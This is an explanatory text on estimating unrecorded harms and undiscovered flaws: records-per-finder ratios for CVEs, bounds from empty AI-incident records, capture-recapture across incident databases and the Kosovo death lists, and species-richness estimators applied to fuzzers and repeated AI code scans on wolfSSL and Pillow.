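For software flaws, a rough way to adjust for scrutiny is to divide by the number of people searching. Lbath and colleagues counted the finders named in CVE records from January to October 2026 and compared them with the same months of 2025, a period in which the whole list more than doubled. Among records that named a finder, there were 2.1 times as many records and 2.6 times as many distinct finders:

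2.1 / 2.6 ≈ 0.81

The number of records per finder therefore fell by about 19%, from roughly 4.6 to 3.7. On this measure, the growth in searching more than accounts for the growth in records. The fall does not show that software had 19% fewer flaws, because the number of finders is a poor measure of search effort.

Lbath and colleagues define a finder as any identity that a record credits, so a finder could be a student who spent one weekend on a single program or a company that ran AI agents on thousands of programs for months. An experienced researcher who starts using AI tools still counts as one finder, no matter how much more code they can search. Most records don't name the tools a finder used, so an analyst can't adjust for the difference in search capacity.

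New finders can also lower the average number of records per finder without anyone becoming less productive. If ten experts find ten flaws each, the average is 10. If twenty beginners join them and find two each, the average drops to 140 / 30 = 4.7. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when 70% of the credits went to finders with no earlier credit since 2018, up from 51% in 2025.

People who search and find nothing never appear in the records. A finder must have at least one credit to count, so the ratio of records to finders can't fall below 1 unless several people share a record. If a hundred researchers examined a very secure product and one of them found a flaw, the product would have one record and one finder, the same score as a product in which the only person who looked found a flaw immediately. 57% of the records from 2026 name no finder at all, including many of the flaws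 that vendors found in their own code.

As with hospital scans, finding fewer flaws per person may mean only that people have already found the easiest ones. But the new searches also found severe flaws. The share of scored records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, and it also rose when Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers constant. An analyst therefore can't assume that someone would already have found a product's severe flaws. Unlike a death, even a critical flaw can go unnoticed until someone examines the right code.

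Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders who use AI publish the number of targets and reports behind each result. An analyst could then count the unsuccessful searches too.

### What zero records can show

Some systems have no recorded incidents. An empty record is still compatible with a recorded rate of about 3 / E. Dividing that by the recording probability gives a 95% upper limit for the harm rate:

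r ≤ 3 / (E × p)

For a system with one million uses and no records, the limit depends heavily on the recording probability:

| Recording probability | Upper limit for the harm rate | Harms in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per million uses | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 per 100,000 uses | 30 |
| 0.01 | 3 per 10,000 uses | 300 |

If the probability of recording an incident is 0.01, a new system with a clean record could still be 150 times as dangerous per use as system A, which has 60 recorded incidents. Showing with 95% confidence that the new system is no more dangerous than A would take 150 million uses without a recorded incident, or 5 million if its recording probability were 0.30.

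Another way to measure the evidence from an empty record is to compare how likely that record is for a safe system and for a dangerous one. For a system with one million uses and a recording probability of 0.30, an empty record is 15 times as likely if the harm rate is 1 per million uses than if it is 10 per million (0.74 against 0.05). At a recording probability of 0.01, it is only 1.09 times as likely (0.99 against 0.90), so someone who was unsure between the two rates should hardly change their mind.

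The recording probability can be far lower than 0.01. The AIID contained six individual cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm, against an estimated 4 million bad responses, or about 1.5 records per million. If the same share applied to a new chatbot, it could give 2 million bad responses and still have a 5% chance of no record. The estimate is rough, and most bad responses are less serious than the cases that became entries. The recording probability would be much higher for deaths, so an absence of records would be more reassuring.

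In the self-driving comparison, the AIID had no incidents in more than half the months, although Abraham and colleagues say California had at least one reported collision every month. They call a period without incidents "no evidenced occurrence" and advise readers to treat it as an absence of evidence.

The same reasoning applies to a product with no CVE records, except that the calculation doesn't include exposure. If each flaw independently had a 5% chance of entering the list, a product could have about 3 / 0.05 = 60 flaws and still have a 5% chance of no records. But flaws don't enter the list independently, because one competent search could reveal many of them at once. The first thing to find out is therefore whether anyone has searched the product.

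When the recording probability is uncertain, a cautious evaluator should use the lowest plausible value. For a little-known product in a language that the database's editors don't read, that value may be close to zero. The upper limit is then so high that the empty record provides almost no evidence of safety.

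## Capture-recapture: estimating incidents no database recorded

An audit can measure how much of a system's harm a database records, but audits are expensive and companies have to cooperate. Capture-recapture estimates the same share from the overlap between existing lists. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then catch a second group. If 30% of the second group have tags, the tagged animals are probably about 30% of the population.

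### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose that one list of AI incidents comes from news stories and has 300 entries for a given year. Another comes from court filings and has 200, and 60 incidents are on both. The news list therefore contains 60 of the 200 court incidents, or 30%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, then 300 is 30% of the total:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

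The news list has n₁ = 300 incidents, the court list has n₂ = 200, and m = 60 appear on both. Together the lists record 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents. The estimated total is n₁n₂/m = 1,000, so an estimated 560 incidents are on neither list. The estimated probability that an incident is recorded is 0.30 for the news list, 0.20 for the court list and 0.44 for at least one of them.

This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is biased when the lists are short, as Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, point out. It also fails completely if the lists share nothing, because m is then zero. Chapman's version reduces the bias and always gives an answer:

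N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (301 × 201) / 61 − 1 ≈ 991

*Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that compared two sources of case reports, gives the matching 95% interval:

N ± 1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

For the two lists, the interval is 991 ± 184, or 807 to 1,175. With a tenth as many incidents (lists of 30 and 20 that share 6), the estimate is 92 and the interval runs from 46 to 138. Its lower limit is barely above the 44 incidents already on record.

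The audit of system A in the previous section is a special case of this method. The database had 60 records, the auditors found 50 harmful events, and 15 were in both, so the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Capture-recapture replaces the audit with a list that someone compiled for another purpose, so it needs stronger assumptions.

### What the estimate assumes

The interval accounts only for random variation. It relies on four assumptions, and violating any one of them can move the estimate by more than the interval's width.

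The first is a closed population, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of events. Suppose 100 of the news incidents happened before the court list began, and 50 of the court incidents happened after the news list ended. The period both lists cover has 200 news incidents and 150 court incidents, with 60 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 500. An analyst who reported the full lists' estimate of 1,000 for that period would be wrong by a factor of two. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* had this difficulty because one of its three sources operated in a limited area for only seven months a year.

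Matching must also be accurate. If the analyst overlooks 10 of the 60 true matches, m falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 1,200. Adding 10 false matches to the 60 true ones would lower the estimate to 857. The dengue researchers could match patients by date of birth, sex, postal code and the date of a blood sample. AI incident entries seldom have such details, so an analyst often has to compare written descriptions. Berenberg and Bagrow compared short descriptions of causes and effects, using software to score the similarity of each pair and counting any score above 0.95 as a match. Raising that threshold would reduce false matches but miss more true ones.

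The third assumption is that the lists are independent, so that an incident's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Lawsuits often attract reporters, which would make a court incident more likely to reach the news list. The odds ratio measures this list dependence. It is the odds of being on the court list for incidents on the news list, divided by the same odds for incidents not on it. The number of incidents on neither list is then

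unrecorded = odds ratio × (240 × 140) / 60 = odds ratio × 560

where 240 incidents are on the news list only and 140 on the court list only.

| Odds ratio between the lists | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | 720 |
| 1 (independent) | 560 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,680 | 2,120 |

Positive dependence makes the usual estimate too low, because the lists overlap more than they would by chance and so appear more complete than they are. Negative dependence makes it too high. We can't tell from the two lists alone which row of the table is right.

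Finally, incidents must have equal chances of capture. Imagine that 100 incidents are prominent and 1,200 are obscure. The news list includes 60 of the prominent ones and 240 of the obscure ones, while the court list includes 50 and 150. If the lists are independent within each group, 30 incidents from each group appear on both lists. The totals are again 300, 200 and 60, so the estimate is still 1,000, but the true number is 1,300. Each list is more likely to include a prominent incident than an obscure one, which makes the lists dependent overall.

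If the lists favour different incidents, the estimate is too high instead of too low. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) illustrates this with two equally populous regions, each favoured by a different list. Suppose each region has 320 incidents. The news list records 240 from the first region and 60 from the second, and the court list records 40 and 160. Both lists include 30 of the same incidents in each region, so the estimate is 1,000 when the true number is 640.

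An analyst who knows each incident's group can avoid both errors by estimating each group's total separately and adding the results. Unequal chances of being recorded also don't bias the estimate if one of the lists is a random sample of all incidents, which is why a good audit that provides such a sample is useful.

### Applying the method to AI incident databases

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI incident databases. The closest use is in Theodoro (2026), *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which applies the method to an AI agent's logs. Inexact matching and dependence between those logs could make the estimate wrong without any warning.

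The AIID, AIM and AIAAIC are the obvious lists to try, but all three rely heavily on news. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from the three databases for *When AI Fails, What's Next?* and could represent each one by a media article. AIM takes its events from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. All three databases are therefore likely to include the same widely reported incidents and miss harms that no newspaper reports. Mengesha and colleagues also expect the sources of the AIID and AIM to overlap substantially. This positive dependence between the lists makes the capture-recapture estimate too low.

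Medical researchers have a similar problem. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctor who codes a diagnosis is often also responsible for reporting the case to other registers, so it advises readers to strongly suspect positive dependence between the sources.

Differences in scope push the estimate up, because AIAAIC records controversies as well as harms. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists, for example, an AIAAIC entry on the material Adobe used to train its Firefly image generator. If 50 of the 200 entries on a second list were controversies outside the first list's scope, the correct estimate would be 300 × 150 / 60 = 750, not 1,000.

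Failed matches also inflate the estimated total by reducing the overlap between databases. When Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the three databases, they instructed the language model comparing records to keep uncertain pairs separate. They reasoned that a missed match leaves a duplicate, while a false match erases an incident. That rule is sensible for building a dataset, but it pushes a capture-recapture estimate up. Dates can also prevent matches, because the researchers mainly compared records dated within 45 days of each other. For incidents with both a known start date and a record date, the record date was a median of 117 days later. Two databases could therefore date the same harm months apart if one used the day it began and the other the day it was reported. Other checks, such as linking records that cite the same article, would catch some of these cases.

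AIM's repeated entries have the same effect. If 40 of the 200 entries on a second list were unmatched repeats, the correct estimate would be 800.

In the pooled data, the estimated total depends heavily on how incidents are matched. The AIID and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 incidents, and AIM supplied 6,129 that neither of them had. If AIM also contained 500 of the 2,872, its list would have 6,629 incidents and the estimated total would be about 38,000. If it contained 1,000 of them, the estimate would be about 20,500. These overlaps are invented, but a somewhat stricter or looser matching rule could plausibly produce a difference of that size. Dependence between the lists lowers the estimate while scope and matching problems raise it, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

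Even a perfect analysis of these databases would miss incidents that no journalist could learn of. If there were another 5,000 harms like those of the credit-scoring model that nobody investigated, neither the news-based lists nor the estimate would change.

The AIID has six individual cases involving chatbots and self-harm from 2025, and AIM has three. Chapman's formula gives a total of 6 if all three of AIM's cases are also in the AIID, 13 if one is, and 27 if none are. These totals are far below the estimated 4 million bad responses that year because capture-recapture can at best estimate how many newsworthy cases the databases missed.

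### What a third list adds

An analyst can't tell from two lists alone whether they are dependent, but a third list can provide some evidence. Suppose the analyst compares the news and court lists with a regulator's list of 530 incidents from user complaints.

| On the news list? | On the court list? | On the complaints list | Not on the complaints list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 45 |
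| Yes | No | 60 | 180 |
| No | Yes | 35 | 105 |
| No | No | 420 | Unknown |

Among the 530 complaints, the analyst can count all four combinations of presence and absence in the news and court lists. The odds ratio between those two lists is (15 × 420) / (60 × 35) = 3, so the lists are positively dependent, at least for incidents that led to a complaint. The dengue researchers used a similar odds ratio to look for dependence between their sources. The two-list estimates also disagree. News and court give 1,000, while news and complaints give 300 × 530 / 75 = 2,120, as do court and complaints.

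Agreement between the estimates from the three pairs of lists would not have proved that the lists were independent. If all three lists over-represented prominent incidents to a similar degree, the estimates could agree and all be too low.

A log-linear model brings all the counts into one equation. Let x, y and z be 1 if an incident is on the news, court and complaints lists respectively, and 0 if it is not:

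log(expected count) = a + b₁x + b₂y + b₃z + c₁₂xy + c₁₃xz + c₂₃yz + dxyz

The b terms describe how much each list records. The c terms, called two-way interactions, describe the dependence between pairs of lists. The last term, d, is the highest interaction and lets the dependence between two lists differ according to whether an incident is on the third.

The equation has eight unknown terms, but the table has only seven known counts. The missing count is the number of incidents on no list, which is what the analyst wants to estimate. One term therefore has to come from an assumption, and analysts usually set d to zero. For these lists, that means the odds ratio between news and court is 3 for incidents without a complaint as well:

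unknown count = 3 × (180 × 105) / 45 = 1,260

Adding the 860 recorded incidents gives a total of 2,120. But if the odds ratio among incidents without a complaint were 6, the total would be 3,380, and if it were 1.5, the total would be 1,490. All three estimates fit the seven known counts exactly, so no test on those counts can show which is right.

An analyst can use the counts to test simpler models. For example, dropping all three c terms assumes that every pair of lists is independent. That model would fit this table badly, because the news and court lists overlap more than independent lists would. A model that keeps only the c term for news and court would fit perfectly.

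Statisticians disagree about how far to simplify the model. In 1972, Stephen Fienberg recommended using the fewest terms that still give an appropriate model, because extra terms make the estimate less precise. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, prefer to keep every term that the data can estimate, because leaving out one that matters can bias the estimated total by any amount. They also argue that researchers should not publish an estimate if nobody can justify an assumption about the missing count.

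A fourth list wouldn't remove the problem, because the highest-order interaction would then involve all four lists, and deciding whether that interaction is zero would be even harder.

### The dispute over deaths in Kosovo

Estimates of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war show how much the assumption can matter. Four lists named 4,400 people killed between 20 March and 22 June 1999. The American Bar Association (ABA), Human Rights Watch (HRW) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe each compiled one from interviews with refugees, and the fourth came from exhumations for the war crimes tribunal.

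Patrick Ball and colleagues, who first analysed the lists in 2002, assumed that the highest-order interaction among the four was zero. This allows any two or three of the lists to be dependent. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues object that the assumption is nearly impossible to judge because it concerns ratios of odds ratios. They prefer to assume that the ABA and HRW lists are independent and to assume nothing about how the other two relate to them.

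The researchers calculated the number of deaths under each assumption:

| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No highest interaction among the four lists | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |
| ABA and HRW independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |

The first figure is their own calculation with every other term kept in the model, not the total Ball and colleagues published. It is imprecise because the formula multiplies and divides fifteen counts, some of them small. For example, only 18 people were on the ABA, HRW and exhumation lists but not on the fourth list. Had there been 24, the estimate would have been about 4,200 higher.

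The second figure is an ordinary two-list estimate. The ABA list had 1,528 names and the HRW list had 685, with 108 in common, so the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues defend the independence assumption by pointing out that the two organisations interviewed people in similar places and made no overt effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses. Similar coverage makes it unlikely that each list favoured areas the other neglected, but more likely that both missed the same deaths, which would make the estimate too low. The researchers acknowledge that HRW chose where to work partly from reports of abuses, which is another reason to expect positive dependence.

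They therefore recalculated the total for different amounts of dependence between the two lists. An odds ratio of about 1.4 gives 12,942 deaths, and reaching 16,941 would take an odds ratio of about 2, which they consider large. Two studies using other data had estimated 12,000 deaths (5,500 to 18,300) and 8,000 (5,800 to 10,200). Both ranges include 9,691, but only the first includes 16,941. The outside evidence therefore fits 9,691 better, though a total of 12,000 or 13,000 is also plausible.

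The Kosovo lists recorded named people who died within about three months. With AI incidents, it would be much less clear which records describe the same event and which events to count.

### Designing a study for AI incidents

A usable study would start with lists that are less closely related. The AIID, AIM and AIAAIC could be merged into one news list, since keeping them separate would add little independent information. Court filings could provide a second list, and regulators' reports a third. For the second, Paeth and colleagues mention a Database of AI Litigation that might serve as a starting point.

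These lists would still be somewhat dependent, because reporters read court filings and regulators read newspapers. The analyst should record how each incident first reached each list and remove entries that one list copied from another. This will become more important if the OECD carries out its plan to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, because each added court ruling would automatically be on both the news list and the court list.

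A random survey of users would come closest to an independent list, but it would work only for common harms. If one user in 1,000 has suffered a harm and the news list records 1% of cases, a survey of 10,000 users would find about ten cases, probably none of them on the news list. For common harms, the survey should ask for enough detail to match cases, including whether the person sued, complained to a regulator or spoke to a journalist.

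All the lists need the same definition of an incident. A study of chatbots and self-harm might count each person who was injured or died in one country in one year, and leave out safety tests and general warnings. Two people should independently match cases across the lists, and the study should report the estimated total under both a strict and a loose matching rule.

If incidents vary in size, the number of people harmed must be estimated separately from the number of incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) provides a model for this. It uses each recorded incident's group, the reporting systems that recorded it and the number of deaths to estimate both how many incidents went unrecorded and how many people died in them. Multiplying the number of unrecorded AI incidents by the average harm in recorded ones would probably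 overestimate the unrecorded harm, since larger incidents attract more attention.

To compare systems, the analyst should estimate each system's incidents separately. Suppose a second list contains 50 incidents for system A and 50 for system B. Of these, 15 also appear among A's 60 news records and 5 among B's 20. The simple estimate is 200 incidents for each system. Chapman's 95% interval runs from 128 to 259 for A and from 73 to 282 for B.

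The analyst should then vary the dependence between the lists. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) presents methods for calculating a range of totals from limits on dependence, so researchers don't have to assume an exact value for it. The table below uses odds ratios of 1 and 3, with 100 million uses of A and 20 million of B.

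| Odds ratio for A's lists | Odds ratio for B's lists | A's total | B's total | B's harm rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 410 | 470 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 410 | 200 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 200 | 470 | 11.8 |

The totals more than double when the odds ratio rises from 1 to 3. But if both systems' lists are equally dependent, the comparison between the systems hardly changes. B has the higher harm rate in every row. If B's lists were independent, A's odds ratio would have to exceed about 8.6 to reverse the ranking. An evaluator could therefore have some confidence that B is more dangerous per use without knowing how many incidents either system had caused.

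This conclusion covers only harms that had some chance of reaching at least one list. If A's worst harms were private and B's were public, B could still rank as more dangerous than A even if it wasn't.

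## Estimating undiscovered vulnerabilities from overlapping findings

Capture-recapture can also use the overlap between separate searches of a program's code to estimate how many flaws remain. These estimates are easier to check than estimates of incidents, because researchers can search an old version of a program and compare their estimate with the flaws found later. Data for two programs allow this check, and in both, the tools had missed many more flaws than the estimates suggested.

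### From design reviews to security

In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remained in software designs. Several engineers read a design separately, and the overlap between their lists of faults gave the estimate. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains that Bell Labs had previously used quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of faults for each reviewer to find per page.

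Vander Wiel and Votta tested the method's accuracy in 1993 with simulated reviews, because nobody could control how hard the faults in a real design were to find. Differences in difficulty make the estimate too low, just as differences in prominence do for incidents. If two reviewers each have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious faults and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones, the estimate is about 24 instead of 40. The estimate would be correct if the reviewers differed only in skill, for example if one found 90% of 40 equally difficult faults and the other found 30%.

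Vander Wiel and Votta recommended sorting faults by difficulty and estimating each group separately, as long as more than one reviewer had found some of the faults in that group. Later studies of real inspections found the same kind of error. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues reported that no model was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the estimates could be much too low.

Geer, a security researcher, proposed using the method to answer the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a real difference if a program has six, but almost none if it has 6,000. Geer suggested commissioning at least three independent penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the same product, and comparing what they find.

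He also described a method that needs no matching. Searchers remove what they find, then search again with the same effort, and the decline in their catch indicates how much is left. If they catch 78 frogs in a pond and then 57, the pond originally held about

78² / (78 − 57) ≈ 290

Geer suggested treating software patches as the removals, but people rarely search for flaws with constant effort. When they search much harder, as they did in 2026, the second catch can be larger than the first, and the formula then gives a negative number of flaws.

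Another option is to plant flaws in the program. If testers find 12 of 20 planted flaws and 30 real ones, their detection rate is 60% and the program had about 50 real flaws, as long as the planted ones were just as hard to find. Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, mention this approach and warn that an estimate of the remaining flaws holds only while the code stays the same. If developers add flaws faster than testers remove them, the estimate is soon out of date.

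All the methods that compare lists require someone to decide which findings match. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show how to avoid this when two inspectors examine many similar items. The estimate of the average number of defects per item is the product of the two inspectors' average counts, divided by the covariance of their counts across items, which measures how much the counts rise and fall together. In a simulation with 10 defects per item and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the estimate had a standard deviation of 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500.

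This method would work poorly for the files in a program, because the formula assumes that every item has the same expected number of defects. If some files have many more defects than others, both inspectors' counts will be high for those files, which raises the covariance and lowers the estimate. With an average of 10 defects per file and a variance of 40 instead of the assumed 10, the estimate would be only 2.5 defects per file.

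### Findings seen once and twice

When a tool has searched a program many times, an analyst can use how often each finding appeared. Ecologists do this to estimate how many species live in a forest. If many species appeared only once in their samples, further searching will probably turn up new ones. The statistician Anne Chao's estimator uses the number seen exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂):

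estimated total = number seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

To see why, suppose there are N species, and the number of times each appears follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. We expect N × e^(−λ) species never to appear, N × λ × e^(−λ) to appear once and N × λ² × e^(−λ) / 2 to appear twice. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives exactly the first. If some species are much rarer than others, the formula tends to underestimate how many never appear, so statisticians treat the result as a minimum.

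Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Here a "species" is a path that an input can take through the program's code. Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images:

| Time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
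| 12 hours | 64 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | 125 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

The estimate after 12 hours was about 18% higher than the final one. The fuzzer went on to find nearly 200 more paths than estimated after 24 hours.

The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of paths seen once by the number of inputs to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was 95 / 125 million, or about one in 1.3 million. Böhme points out that the same figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new vulnerability, if the fuzzer can recognise one. Because fuzzers are fast, they can find many new paths even when the chance per input is this low. This one found about 300 over the next six days, though none of them crashed the program.

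Böhme tested the estimator on six programs. For four, the estimated total came within 10% of its 100-hour value in the first 12 hours, and for the other two it took 48 hours. Because the test compared the estimator only with its own later results, it shows that the estimates stabilize but not that they are accurate. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93% after 48 hours to 89% after 100 hours, even though the fuzzer had found more paths in the meantime.

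One reason for such reversals is that this kind of fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and generates variations on them, so one lucky input can lead it to a new part of the program. Böhme also stresses that the estimates cover only what the fuzzer can reach. A flaw it can't trigger will never appear, so the formula provides no information about it.

### Repeated scans by AI models

AI models can give different answers each time they search the same code, so their findings suit this method too. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models search ten small JavaScript applications for flaws, five times each. They compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, a conventional scanner sold by their employer. The models also reported 161 findings that weren't on Snyk Code's list:

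| Runs that reported the finding | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of extra findings | 80 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 22 |

For a small number of runs, the second term of Chao's formula needs a correction of (runs − 1) / runs:

161 + (4/5) × 80² / (2 × 24) ≈ 268

If the models kept searching, they would therefore eventually report at least another 107 extra findings. The estimate includes false alarms, so it doesn't show that the applications contain 268 extra flaws.

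A false alarm can recur every time a scan is repeated. In one application, the models reported in all 25 runs that an attacker could tamper with a database query. But the function only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another application, the models reported a similar problem in all 25 runs, and Tal and colleagues think that one is probably a real flaw that Snyk Code missed. The estimator treats the two findings identically, so someone would have to check the findings first and apply the formula only to the confirmed ones.

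The 161 findings also aren't all different. Tal and colleagues counted them separately for each configuration, so a flaw that all five configurations reported could count five times. Within a configuration, a finding counted as new if the model gave a different line number. Suppose 20 of the 80 findings seen only once were repeats of findings that appeared in three or more runs. The estimate would fall from 268 to 201, because the formula squares the number of findings seen only once.

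A stable list isn't necessarily complete, either. The Claude Opus 4.6 Medium configuration matched 25 of Snyk Code's 44 findings and reported all 25 in every run. It also reported five other findings, each in more than one run. Because no finding appeared only once, the estimator adds nothing to the total of 30. Yet the configuration missed 19 of Snyk Code's findings. Some of those may not be serious, and Snyk has an interest in its own scanner looking good, but at least some are probably real flaws that this configuration would keep missing however often it ran.

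### Testing the estimates on wolfSSL

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because the researchers searched for flaws that the vendor later confirmed. Their tool, BugStone-E2E, turns past CVE fixes into rules for finding similar mistakes in other code. They ran it on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, along with tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa. The release notes for the next three versions listed 68 CVE records, and the researchers could locate 64 of the flaws in the old code.

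| Tool | Known flaws found (of 64) |
|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E, two configurations combined | 35 |
| OpenAI's Codex security tool | 22 |
| Anthropic's tool | 15 |
| Visa's tool | 3 |
| Any of them | 43 |
| None of them | 21 |

This is close to the experiment that Geer proposed, with AI tools instead of hired experts. To apply the two-list formula, we can treat BugStone-E2E's findings as one list and the other three tools' combined findings as the other. The published totals don't give the exact overlap, but they do limit it. The second list has at least 22 flaws, because Codex alone found that many, and at most 22 + 15 + 3 = 40. Eight of its flaws are missing from BugStone-E2E's list, so the overlap is between 14 and 32:

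| Flaws on the second list | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 14 | 35 × 22 / 14 = 55 |
| 40 | 32 | 35 × 40 / 32 ≈ 44 |

Any overlap within these limits gives an estimated total of 44 to 55 flaws, below the true total of 64. The tools together found 43 flaws, so the formula implies that they missed 1 to 12, when they actually missed 21.

Chance could explain the shortfall only if the second list was very short. The 95% interval from Chapman's version of the formula just reaches 64 if that list had 22 or 23 flaws, and falls short of 64 if it had more. A list that short would mean that Anthropic's and Visa's tools together added at most one flaw to those that Codex found.

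More likely, the tools tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Four of the 21 missed flaws were in files that none of the tools could read properly, including some in assembly, a low-level language. Another involved reusing a number that must be different each time the library encrypts a message. BugStone-E2E's rules check for mistakes at particular places in the code, but no single line is wrong in this flaw.

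The results depend on how Wu and colleagues matched findings to flaws. They counted a flaw as found if a tool reported a problem in the same function as the eventual fix, even if the tool reported the wrong cause. Their automatic matching agreed with human judgments in 59 of 63 cases. If it counted some missed flaws as found, the tools missed more than 21 flaws.

The test may also have been too easy. Anthropic found nine of the 64 flaws by searching wolfSSL with its own AI models, so the list may over-represent flaws that AI can find. The list also can't include flaws that nobody has discovered.

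### Ten runs on Pillow

Wu and colleagues also ran BugStone-E2E ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. The tool first applies fixed rules to find suspicious places in the code, then uses an AI model to check each one. The rules found the same 8,115 places every time, but the model's judgments varied. Each run reported between 125 and 147 flaws. Together, the runs reported 243 different flaws, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

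The researchers used Chao's method to estimate that the tool would eventually report about 302 flaws and that the ten runs had found about 80% of them.

Developers later disclosed and fixed 21 flaws that were present in this version of Pillow. Only 5 of them were among the 8,115 places that the model checked. Of the other 16, the tool's rules never picked out 14, in 8 cases because it had no rule for that type of flaw, and an automatic filter removed 2. The ten runs reported 4 of the 5 at least once, which is 80% of the known flaws in the places checked but only 19% of all 21.

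Repeated runs did help find the flaws the model could detect. A typical run reported only one of those five, so running the tool ten times roughly quadrupled the number of known flaws it found, but more runs could not have raised that number above five.

Using a better model would not have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues gave six other models the same 8,115 places to check, including some models that cost over five times as much per run. The original model's ten runs had already reported nearly everything reported by the three models with the most findings. The models agreed partly because they all checked the same places, so their agreement is weak evidence that few flaws remained.

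An evaluator needs a different method to find the flaws that the first one can't detect. In the wolfSSL test, the other tools found eight flaws that BugStone-E2E had missed, and more runs of BugStone-E2E might not have found them, however many there were.

### Is the supply of flaws limited?

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that estimating how many flaws remain is a mistake, because there will always be more. He rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing results because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the samples aren't independent.

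Spring bases his main argument on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Spring argues that a procedure for identifying every insecure state of every program could also solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist.

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but Spring argues that a program connected to a network behaves like an unlimited machine because it can exchange data indefinitely. Even an isolated program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible states, far more than the 10^77 that cryptographers consider impossible to search.

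The argument shows that nobody can be certain of having found every flaw, but not that flaws are numerous, or equally numerous in every program. A single flaw can produce an enormous number of insecure states, so a program with countless insecure states could have only a handful of flaws to fix. Spring accepts that careful development reduces the number of flaws, and leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw too expensive for attackers to find.

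Two people searching a program with a huge number of flaws will seldom find the same one, so the rate of rediscovery provides some evidence of how many flaws there are. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, rediscovering half would take about 12 years. The low rate fits Spring's view, but a limited supply of flaws could produce the same rate if few people were searching or they looked in different places.

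The estimate also predates the use of AI to search for flaws. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public. More duplicate reports wouldn't necessarily mean that flaws are running out, because people with similar AI tools will tend to find the same ones, as seems to have happened in wolfSSL.

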